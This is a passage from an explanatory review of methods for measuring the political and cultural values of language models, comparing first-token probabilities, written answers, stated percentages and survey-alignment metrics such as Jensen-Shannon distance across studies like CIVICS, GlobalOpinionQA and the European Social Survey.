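where C₁ and A₁ are the Chinese and American refusal rates on political prompts, and C₂ and A₂ are the rates on the others. If the Chinese models refused 20 points more often on both kinds of prompt, the result would be zero, because they would simply be more cautious in general. To judge whether a result could be chance, the researchers recalculate it for all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight models "Chinese". The most extreme result possible would therefore have a 1 in 70 chance of arising from arbitrary labels. With one Chinese model among five, there are only five ways to assign the label, and the model with the most refusals would get it one time in five.

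### Where the models differed most

For each statement, Pistilli and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the five models' agreement scores, then averaged the results by value label and by source. Scores varied most on German statements about restricting asylum from the far-right AfD, Italian statements about LGBTQI rights from the LGBTQI organization Arcigay, and Turkish statements about skilled immigration from the CHP, Turkey's main opposition party. The paper does not explain how the calculation treats refusals, which have no score.

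The AfD statement demands an end to the "legal and social privilege of Turkish citizens in Germany" and sometimes of relatives in Turkey. In English translation, it produced these answers:

- Llama answered that the statement is true, and listed supposed privileges such as dual citizenship.
- Command-R answered that it is false, because the privileges are smaller than claimed and often reciprocal. Its example was an agreement that lets Turkish citizens visit Germany without a visa. There was no such agreement, and Turkish tourists needed a visa.
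- Gemma called the statement "highly controversial and inappropriate" and wrote that it promotes discrimination.

Qwen declined to give an opinion, and Mistral wrote that it could not judge the statement without more context and evidence.

A judge that relies on the opening words will record Llama as agreeing with the AfD. But Llama's explanation mostly supports the premise that privileges exist, and someone can believe this without wanting to end them. Command-R disputes the size of the privileges, partly based on an invented fact. Only Gemma's answer clearly takes a position on the demand itself. The scores would vary widely, but most of that variation need not come from different values.

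The Arcigay statement accuses "the majority that supports Giorgia Meloni" of propaganda against LGBTQI people. In Italian, this phrase means the governing coalition in parliament, but in English it is ambiguous. Command-R took it to mean most of Meloni's supporters, and called the statement false because it generalizes about them. Llama agreed with the statement, and Gemma declined to comment on politics. At least part of this disagreement therefore comes from the ambiguity.

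### Answering a question of fact

Two more examples show how easily a model can answer a factual question instead of the intended question about values. A German statement calls accessibility "a quality standard for a modern country" and an economic necessity. Mistral agreed, describing accessibility as a fundamental right. Command-R answered that the statement is false because accessibility, though important, is not a universal standard that defines a modern country. This answer endorses accessibility and disputes the definition, but it could count as disagreement with a statement on disability rights.

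The surrogacy example is British guidance that the surrogate is the child's legal parent at birth. Command-R answered that this is true and named the United Kingdom as a typical case. Mistral answered that it is not universally true, because in some places the intended parents are the legal parents. The answers differ because the models assumed different jurisdictions. Both are reasonable, and neither expresses a view on surrogacy.

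Pistilli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences may come from properties of the models other than their values, and they encourage researchers to read the answers in an online viewer. However, much of the trouble comes from the question itself, because a model that has to judge whether a demand is true will look for some factual claim inside it. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this problem. They started with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, many of them purely factual, and selected 550 questions that call for a judgment. These include "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" but not questions about the current immigration rate. For the AfD statement, the equivalent would be to ask whether Germany should end the privileges, and perhaps first whether they exist.

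### The two methods compared on Llama 3 8B

CIVICS directly compares written answers with Yes/No probabilities only once. The comparison uses probabilities from the base version of Llama 3 8B and written answers from the chat version, and it includes only the statements in their original languages.

For this comparison, the researchers added two variants of the written prompt, one beginning "Given the controversy surrounding it" and the other "Given the evidence supporting it". They labeled a statement "agree" if at least two of the three answers scored 4 or 5, "disagree" if at least two scored 1 or 2, and "neutral" otherwise.

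With both methods, agreement was more common than disagreement, and the disagreement was mostly on immigration and social welfare. This overlap is mildly reassuring because the methods are quite different. But the written answers led to fewer neutral ratings, and the rates of agreement also differed, especially on social welfare.

The scoring rules alone could make Llama's views look firmer when it can explain its answers. Random answers count as neutral half the time under the Yes/No rule. Under the rule for written answers, they would count as neutral only about 30 percent of the time if the judge's five scores were random and equally likely.

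The rules also differ in how they handle a model's tendency to answer "Yes". The Yes/No test includes negative questions, so this tendency produces neutral ratings. None of the three written prompts reverses the question, so a chat model that opens every answer with "Yes, the statement is true" would count as agreeing with every statement, including ones that contradict each other.

The added wording also varies by language. The English and Turkish versions of the favorable prompt mention evidence, the German one mentions a consensus, and the French and Italian ones mention support. A model may reasonably give more weight to evidence than to support, so differences between languages in this comparison are hard to interpret.

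The base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B also had different training, which can substantially change the stances a model expresses. Bhatia and colleagues measured this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before, during and after fine-tuning, using the same questions and judge throughout. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

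Fine-tuning alone can thus change the share of neutral answers by far more than many of the cultural differences researchers look for, and the effect depends on the training data. Fine-tuning on WildChat made the model more neutral. If Meta's training had a similar effect on Llama 3 8B, the method would have had to counteract it, and the method's own effect would be larger than the CIVICS comparison suggests.

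### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean comparison would apply both methods to the same version of the model, and preferably to both versions. CIVICS has Yes/No probabilities only for the base model and written answers only for the chat model. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the base model's Yes/No ratings and 30 percent of the chat model's written ratings are neutral. If 55 percent of the chat model's Yes/No ratings were neutral, changing the method would account for 25 of the 30 points of difference. If only 35 percent were neutral, changing the version would account for 25 points. The chat model's Yes/No probabilities are easy to measure when the model is open. A base model can also write answers, and Bhatia and colleagues prompted theirs to do this by adding "Response:" after the question.

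Both methods would also need the same questions, including the negative ones, in the same format. The judge would sort each written answer into Yes, No or neither, and the researchers would apply the same majority rule to both sets of results. Refusals would have their own category. In the Llama comparison, a statement counts as neutral if the model refused to respond to it under all three prompts, which hides the distinction between refusal and neutrality that written answers are supposed to reveal.

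It would be better to draw perhaps 50 written answers per prompt, rather than a single greedy one, and compare the share that amount to "Yes" with the probability of "Yes". The researchers should also compare the methods statement by statement, because two methods can both show 20 percent disagreement on immigration even if the model rejects entirely different statements under each.

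## Does the most probable first token match the written answer?

In the CIVICS comparison of the two methods, the probabilities came from a base model and the written answers from a chat model. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) took both from the same chat models. It used 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. The six models, all from 2023, were Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B.

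First-token evaluation takes the option letter with the highest log probability as the answer, and the researchers included the letter for "Refused" among the options. The models also wrote answers using greedy decoding, and a classifier assigned each one to an option or to refusal. To build the classifier, the researchers labeled 2,070 answers by hand and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80 percent of them. It classified 99 percent of the rest correctly, compared with 55 percent for simple string matching, so classifier errors can explain very little of the results below.

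Each question appeared with its options in ten different orders and with four different instructions. The loosest instruction was to select one option. The next was to give only a single letter, and the third was to start with a single letter. The fourth added an example of the format, a dummy question ending in "Answer: C".

The most probable first token and the written answer disagreed 66.2 percent of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. Two random picks among four options would disagree 75 percent of the time, so the first token gave little information about what Llama 2 7B wrote. Asking models to start their answer with a letter reduced the mismatch for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but did not remove it.

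Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers changed over the ten option orders. They used entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree and rises as they scatter. These are the results for the loosest instruction:

| Model | First token | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
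| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Text answers were more consistent for five of the six models, although the difference for Mistral 7B v0.1 was tiny and disappeared under the two single-letter instructions. Refusals probably account for some of the advantage, because a model that declines a question in all ten orders scores zero, which counts as perfect consistency. Llama 2 7B refused most often and showed the largest gap, so its text may be consistent because it reliably declines rather than because it favors one option.

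### Why the two readings differ

Refusals cause some of the mismatches. When a model's written response is a refusal, first-token evaluation still compares the probabilities of the answer letters and records a choice. Llama 2 7B's refusal rate peaked at 51.4 percent, so written refusals can account for at most that much of its 66.2 percent mismatch rate, and at least 14.8 points must have other causes.

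Another cause of mismatch is that a chat model may open with "Sure" and name its choice later. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, that Llama 2 always starts with a space token and that Gemma 7B usually repeats the word "Answer:" first. Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the probability method slightly more robust, but still less robust than using the written answer.

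The follow-up used MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, whose correct answers show which reading is more accurate. For Gemma 7B, the most probable first token and the written answer disagreed on 56.8 percent of questions. The first token was correct on 30.2 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the written answer was correct on 50.8 percent. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which nearly always starts its answer with an option letter when asked to, the two disagreed on 10.2 percent of questions and were about equally accurate.

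A third problem was the example template, which made the mismatch worse in five of the six models than the instruction to start with a letter did. Under first-token evaluation, Llama 2 70B chose "C" about 85 percent of the time with the template, compared with 32.1 percent with the instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly. The researchers had shuffled the options, so a model responding to their content would not favor one letter so heavily. When Wang and colleagues changed the example's answer to "A/B/C", the choices shifted toward A and B. The model was copying the example, and a researcher who read only the probabilities could have mistaken the copying for an opinion.

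### Newer models

These models are about three years old, and later ones are better at following instructions, but the first token is still unreliable. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter. They then repeated the test with the model's answer already started with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table gives their results on MMLU. The accuracy columns compare only the letters, as first-token evaluation does.

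| Model | Top token is a letter | With fixed opening | Accuracy | With fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B would start its answer with a letter on fewer than one question in ten, yet its most probable letter was correct 63.1 percent of the time. The letters' probabilities can therefore be informative even when a model would rarely write a letter first, but they aren't always. For Gemma 2 9B, the most probable letter was correct 33.9 percent of the time without the fixed opening and 72.1 percent of the time with it.

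Even when the most probable first token is an option letter, it may not be the model's answer, because "A" can be the start of "A possible answer could be C". The fixed opening also helps with this problem, but on questions about values it makes it harder for the model to decline, so the model may choose an option when it would otherwise have refused.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows how little probability the option letters may have in a recent chat model. On school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its top opening token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003. The base version spreads its probability more widely. If the chat model gave "This" the same 0.995 probability at the start of a reply about immigration, all the option letters together would have at most 0.005, and first-token evaluation would be ranking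 the letters by their shares of that remainder. Forcing the chat model to begin with a different token hardly changed how often it solved the mathematics problems, which also suggests that the first token is a poor predictor of the eventual answer.

The results for surveys point the same way. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of getting answers from Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models, using 32 million simulated responses. They presented the options as letters or as full text, in the original or reversed order, and measured agreement across the four formats with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 for first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the software forced the model to write one of the options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then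 classified its own answer.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against methods based on token probabilities. However, they had models simulate individual American and German survey respondents, and they leave open whether the results apply to tests of a model's own alignment.

### Scoring the whole answer

A researcher can also score the complete option, such as "A. Strongly agree", instead of its letter. Wang and colleagues did not test this. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, compared it with the other two methods on 206 World Values Survey questions. Each method gives option o a share of the total:

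- First token: p(o) = exp(z₀) / Σ exp(z), where z₀ is the raw score of the option's letter and the sum runs over all the letters.
- Whole sequence: p(o) = (1 / PPL₀) / Σ (1 / PPL), where PPL₀ is the perplexity of the option's full text.
- Text: p(o) = n / N, where n is the number of times the model chose the option in N written answers.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long option does not score badly just because it is long.

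Shen and colleagues changed the prompt style, reversed the option labels and replaced letters with numbers. The results of all three methods changed noticeably, especially with smaller models, but those of whole-sequence scoring changed least. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites this as evidence against earlier work that favored written answers.

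Part of whole-sequence scoring's advantage probably comes from the arithmetic. Suppose the letters A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and each option has three more tokens, which the model predicts with near certainty because it is copying them from the prompt. First-token scoring gives A a share of 75 percent. Whole-sequence scoring multiplies the four token probabilities for each option and takes the fourth root, which yields 0.88 for A and 0.67 for B, so A's share is 57 percent. If a new prompt swaps the probabilities of the two letters, A's share falls by 50 points under first-token scoring but only 14 under whole-sequence scoring, although the preferred option changes from A to B under both.

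The results fit this explanation. When the prompt style changed, the shares moved least under whole-sequence scoring for every model, but the winning option changed less often under that method only for Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. A study that reports only the winning option may therefore gain less from whole-sequence scoring than GYROval's summary implies.

In the same experiments, written answers were steadier than first tokens for the Llama and Qwen models when the option order or labels changed, but not consistently steadier when the prompt style changed. "A" with a space before it is a different token from "A" without one, and reading the probability of one instead of the other could change the first-token answer to more than half of the questions.

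### Dilemmas in place of survey questions

Some researchers prefer first-token probabilities because they can differ from the written answer. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) argue that direct questions about values tend to draw refusals or neutral replies. Llama 3.2 3B refused to answer their survey questions 10 percent of the time when a one-line instruction told it to answer as a person from a given country, and 30 percent of the time when it was given a detailed profile of such a person. Qwen 3 4B placed 40 percent of its answers at 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale.

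They therefore turned the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map into 600 dilemmas, which Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted and the researchers selected. In place of a question about how important religion is, a company is considering replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the plan. The researchers assign the letters A and B to the two options at random and compute

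P = exp(z₊) / (exp(z₊) + exp(z₋))

Here z₊ is the raw score of the letter for the secular-rational or self-expression option, and z₋ is the raw score of the letter for the traditional or survival option. The mT5 profiles use the same kind of two-way share.

On the 300 held-out dilemmas, all three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B) leaned further toward secular-rational and self-expression values than in their direct answers. Dang and colleagues treat the dilemma results as closer to the models' latent preferences. But the direct test classified text about abstract questions, while the dilemma test used probabilities for concrete ones, so either change, or both, could explain the shift. Reading the models' written answers to the same dilemmas would show which change mattered.

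The dilemmas also need to measure the right values. Two people and a judge model checked the 300 test items for topic, neutrality and realism, and 296 passed by majority vote. The researchers also gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey questions and a sample of the dilemmas. For six of the ten items, answers to the survey question were significantly correlated with choices in the matching dilemmas. Five of these correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.65, but the one for trust was −0.30, so at most five items behaved as intended. The dilemmas about national pride, for example, set nationalism against cosmopolitanism, which is not quite what the survey question measures.

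Some evidence suggests that the choices depend on more than the letters. Dang and colleagues used the other 300 dilemmas to calculate the average difference between a model's internal activity for the two kinds of option. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity as it processed new dilemmas shifted its choices one way, and subtracting it shifted them the other way. This shows that the model represents the contrast between the options in a form that affects what it chooses, but not that its default choice is a conviction that refusals normally hide.

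### Leanings that never appear in the text

P compares only A and B, so it can favor one of them strongly even when the model would almost always write something else, perhaps a refusal. Reporting P alongside the combined probability of the two letters would reveal such cases.

A preference between two improbable letters could still reflect a real leaning, as the letters were informative for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU. It could also be close to noise, as it was for Gemma 2 9B. Questions about values have no answer key to settle this, but a researcher can check whether the leaning persists across different option orders and wordings, and whether it predicts anything else.

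So far, survey answers have only weakly predicted how models rate actions in everyday situations. Shen and colleagues asked models to rate actions such as taking a spouse's elderly parents into the home or finding them a care facility. The ratings usually correlated with the corresponding survey answers at only 0.1 to 0.3, whichever scoring method the researchers used. With written answers, the correlation reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models, but not consistently for others.

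In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap between formats when the model writes every answer. They gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models, which rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote free answers. The researchers then ranked the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, by how strongly each set of answers expressed them. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.037 for a standard values questionnaire and free answers. Some of this gap may come from the software that labeled the free answers, since different labeling methods often disagreed about the same text. Option order also affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough valid data.

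Wang and colleagues make a strong case that first-token evaluation is a poor substitute for reading what a chatbot tells its users, but they do not show that the probabilities are meaningless. The dilemmas reveal a model's preference when only two letters count as answers. This can matter in practice because some software restricts a model to a fixed set of options. However, there is little evidence yet that this preference guides what the model writes when it is free to answer in other ways.

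### Models that reason first, and services that hide probabilities

Many current models write a passage of reasoning before they answer, so their first token belongs to the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after it instead, but the probability methods were especially prone to invalid answers with these models. There is also a more basic difficulty. The probability of an answer now depends on the reasoning before it:

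P(answer | question) = Σᵣ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

The sum runs over every passage r that the model might write. If half of these passages argue for "agree" and half for "disagree", the probability of "agree" may be close to 1 after one passage and close to 0 after another, although the overall probability is 0.5. A researcher therefore has to sample many passages and average the probabilities, which saves little work over counting the written answers.

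Commercial services often do not provide these probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues note that OpenAI's service returns them for at most the 20 most probable tokens, so an answer letter ranked lower gets none. For reasoning models, the request can fail entirely. A post in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", and another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting log probabilities from these two models with reasoning switched off, but a study that did this would describe the models without their reasoning. According to OpenAI's current API reference, the available settings differ between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

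Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the request for log probabilities as ignored. According to the page, most unsupported settings produce no error, so a researcher's program could request log probabilities, run normally and return none. One developer could get them for Gemini through Google's cloud platform but found no such option in Google's newer interface, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

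Studies based on probabilities therefore mostly cover open models. Didenko and colleagues wanted to include commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they scored written choices, running each question at least 30 times on each of 20 models. They kept the options in a fixed order after a pilot found no substantial order effects. However, the option that counts toward the score was listed second in 129 of the 141 questions where an automatic check could identify it, so a model with a slight preference for second options would score higher on both of the benchmark's scales.

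Repeated sampling can estimate the missing probabilities, but a few answers are not enough. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10 percent has an 81 percent chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. With two options, this temperature lowers the option's probability from 10 percent to about 4 percent, which makes it easier to miss. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, finds that the decoding method and whether the model reasons first significantly affect results on World Values Survey questions, and recommends letting models reason and drawing dozens of samples. With 50 samples at temperature 1, a share near 50 percent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This is precise enough to distinguish a firm preference from an even split, but not to detect a five-point difference between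 two prompt languages on a single question.

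## Comparing models with national surveys: GlobalOpinionQA

CIVICS contains no human answers, so it can't show which public a model resembles. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA to make that comparison. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. For each question, it gives the share of respondents in each country who chose each option. Most of the questions are about politics and policy or particular regions and countries, so much of the dataset concerns current affairs rather than values.

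The team tested a single model, an Anthropic chatbot trained with human ratings and a written set of principles. They used first-token evaluation with a fixed opening. Each prompt gave a question and its lettered options, then started the model's reply with "my answer would be" and an opening bracket, so that the next token should be a letter. They recorded the probability of each letter and compared these probabilities with the national shares.

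### The Jensen-Shannon distance

Let P be the model's probabilities and Q a country's shares. Their average M has Mᵢ = (Pᵢ + Qᵢ) / 2 for each option i. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far P and Q each lie from this average:

D(P, Q) = √[ ½ Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ / Mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ / Mᵢ) ]

D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. The similarity is 1 − D, and a country's overall score is its average similarity over the questions its people answered. Not every country answered every question, so two countries' scores can be based on different questions.

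One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41.2 percent of Americans chose it. If these are the only two options, averaging the model's probabilities with the American shares gives 0.213 for the economy and 0.787 for democracy. The first sum in the formula is then 0.267 and the second is 0.145. Half their total is 0.206, and the square root of that is 0.454. Subtracting this from 1 gives a similarity of about 0.55. The same steps give 0.49 for Turkey, where 48.67 percent chose the economy, and 0.22 for Russia, where 83.08 percent did.

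Durmus and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithms. Natural logarithms would give 0.62 for the United States and 0.35 for Russia. They would shrink every distance by 17 percent, so the ranking of countries would stay the same. However, scores from studies that use different bases are not comparable.

The distance also ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a country agrees strongly that employers should put citizens first. A model that always answers "agree" is then as far from that country as one that always answers "disagree strongly". Several later studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far answers would have to move along the scale.

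### Results from 2023

The model's answers to the unmodified questions were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the training text was mostly English and the human ratings came mainly from North Americans. The amount of training on ratings did not strongly affect whose opinions the answers resembled, which suggests that the training text mattered more. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak that language. The model is now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

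Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond brought its answers closer to that country's overall, but not on every question. One Pew question is whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. By default, the model assigned a probability of 0.8 percent to "unacceptable" and 67.3 percent to "depends on the situation". When the prompt named Russia, "unacceptable" rose to 73.9 percent and "acceptable" got 0.5 percent, although 42.1 percent of Russians chose "acceptable". In its written answer, the model cited conservative views on sexuality and Orthodox Christian morality.

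Naming Russia in the prompt moved the model from 30 percentage points below the Russian figure for "unacceptable" to 43 points above it. Yet the Jensen-Shannon similarity, calculated with the other options merged into one, rose slightly from 0.61 to 0.63, because the distance gives extra weight to errors in percentages near zero. A rise in the average score under country prompting can therefore include questions on which the model has adopted a stereotype.

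### Why a chat model's probabilities are so concentrated

A low similarity score can mean that a model favors a different option from the public, or that it favors the same option much more strongly. On the question about democracy, the model and most Americans favor the same option, but the similarity is only 0.55 because the model assigns that option nearly all the probability while Americans are divided. A hypothetical model that gave each option 50 percent would score 0.92 with the United States and 0.70 with Russia. One that gave 55 percent to the economy, which most Americans did not choose, would still score 0.88 with the United States.

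Base models learn from the writing of many people, and they predict it better by spreading probability over several continuations. Training for conversation then rewards particular replies, but it does not require the model to take the other side in 41 replies out of 100.

The evidence fits this account. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared models with American and Japanese answers to GlobalOpinionQA questions. Models were closer to the human distributions before training on human ratings than after it, and they also spread their probability more widely. Some of the base models' advantage may come from this wider spread alone, as it would for the invented 50–50 model.

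Further training can also change which answer is most probable. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares how 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models choose one of 30 numbers. In every pair, the tuned model's probabilities were less evenly spread. One base model's most probable number was 17, at 0.178, while its tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993. The task doesn't measure opinions, but it shows that when a chat model is nearly certain of an answer, its base model did not necessarily prefer that answer.

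The concentration does not always come with better answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models more confident on knowledge and reasoning tests without a matching gain in accuracy.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, show that the problem can arise even when the model is given the right percentages. They told models to simulate a coin with a stated probability of heads, and the token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated figures. The results were much closer when the models wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages directly.

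### Sampling answers or asking for percentages

Repeated sampling does not solve this problem, because separate draws at temperature 1 only reproduce the probabilities the model already assigns. An option with a probability of 1.35 percent will appear about once in 74 draws. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 50 draws for each of 100 combinations of an OpinionQA question and a described person. In 57 of these combinations, all 50 answers were identical, although real people who fit the same description would often disagree.

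If the model is instead asked for 30 answers in one reply, it can take its earlier answers into account and vary the next ones. A third method is a verbalized distribution, in which the model states a percentage for each option. Meister and colleagues compared these methods with log probabilities on American opinion questions, a survey of interest in books, and 100 GlobalOpinionQA questions on which countries disagree strongly. They prompted the model to answer as a particular group. The table shows the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

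| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Log probabilities | Log probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

For all three models, the raw log probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share, which ignores the question and would score 0.363. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's error but did little for Llama's. Temperature can't change which option is most probable, so much of GPT-4's original error must have come from how concentrated its probabilities were.

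*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) also found that stated percentages did best. On World Values Survey questions, with 100 as a perfect match, five models averaged 54.3 when the researchers drew five answers, 54.4 when they reworded the question five times, and 74.6 when the models stated percentages. Five answers allow only a rough estimate. The researchers also trained a simple regression on human survey data to correct each method's output, which brought all three averages to about 81. This correction is useful for predicting opinion, but the corrected figures partly reflect the human data, so they are weaker evidence about the model.

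Larger models and those with more training seem better at stating such percentages. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) finds smaller errors in larger models and, with one exception, in models trained beyond the base stage. Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

### What a model can report and what it answers

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) treats the percentages a model states as its knowledge of a population, and its log probabilities as its behavior, meaning how it would answer the question itself. The two can differ, just as a person can know that most Russians put the economy before democracy and still prefer democracy.

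Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 3.1 32B were asked to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. On 37 percent of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest log probability. The figure was 38 percent when the prompt named no country.

Stated percentages matched the surveys better than log probabilities did, scoring 0.84 to 0.88 against 0.77 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were hardly better at identifying a country's most common answer, but they came closer to the spread of human answers, though they were slightly too even. On a scale from 0 (everyone chooses the same option) to 1 (an even split), the human answers averaged 0.77, the stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and the log probabilities 0.17 to 0.51.

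The log probabilities are "behavior" only in a loose sense. The prompt restricts the answer to a single letter, and the model is certain to give the most probable letter only under greedy decoding. As the tests of first tokens showed, a model that writes freely may decline to answer or say something else. A model's answer to a prompt that names no population is better evidence of its own leanings, preferably checked against its written answers.

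Stated percentages are harder to interpret when the prompt names no population. *Speak vs. Know* instructs the model to rely on its understanding of how humans may respond, so the model is estimating the opinions of unspecified people. A close match with the United States could mean that the model treats Americans as typical, which would be a bias worth knowing about but not evidence that it shares American values.

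Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, collected stated percentages from eight models, including GPT-5, on 144 World Values Survey questions. With no country named, DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) among the countries they highlight, and further from Myanmar (0.788) and Egypt (0.786). This pattern resembles the 2023 result, but the percentages may reflect which publics the model treats as the default.

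Mongolia also scored surprisingly high. In 2025, the researchers suggested that DeepSeek-R1 had picked up indirect information about the country from regional media or text in other languages. *Speak vs. Know*, by the same three researchers, offers a simpler explanation. Mongolia ranked second of 66 for OLMo because Mongolian opinion and the model's stated percentages are both spread almost evenly over the options, so the score had little to do with Mongolian views.

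As a compromise, they propose a weighted mix of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, the mix had the same top answer as the log probabilities 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the stated percentages alone. But it was further from human opinion, with a total variation distance of 33.8 percent instead of 28.8 percent. Mongolia fell to tenth place for OLMo. The mix may be useful for simulating survey respondents, but as a measure of values it combines a model's own answer with its estimate of other people's answers. Reporting the top answer and the spread separately would be easier to interpret.

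The choice still matters for current work with GlobalOpinionQA. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses the dataset to compare ways of predicting opinion, with first-token probabilities and a Jensen-Shannon measure.

### The people behind a country average

GlobalOpinionQA records how a country's answers to each question are divided, but not which groups gave which answers. If half a country holds one view and half holds another, the data look the same whether the divide is between young and old or runs evenly through every age group. A model could therefore match the national figures and still be much closer to some citizens' views than to others'.

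In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) test this by comparing models with individuals. They put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. The survey data cover 50,116 people interviewed in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey over the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen the latter's questions and published results in training.

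Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and the researchers took its most common answer. For a respondent and a question, the match is

1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / number of options

They average this over the questions that every model answered. This leaves out eight questions, several on controversial topics, that at least one model refused all 20 times.

Average scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745, but a higher score does not necessarily mean closer values. If respondents were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75, and one that always answered 10 would score 0.55. Wightman and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large in the main text, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large in the appendix, as models that tend to answer near the midpoint. These three have the highest scores of the ten. Wightman and colleagues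 put little weight on the absolute scores. When they resampled the models' answers, the differences between groups of respondents were more stable. The tendency of some groups to choose extreme answers did not explain the main patterns.

On average, the models were closer to respondents with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from religious respondents. The gap between Protestants and Muslims was 0.051, the largest within any of the 15 social characteristics. The gap between Sweden, the closest country, and Bulgaria, the furthest, was larger, at 0.090. Differences in population makeup explain little of the gaps between countries. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar mix of ages, education, religion and the other characteristics hardly changed the spread of the country averages.

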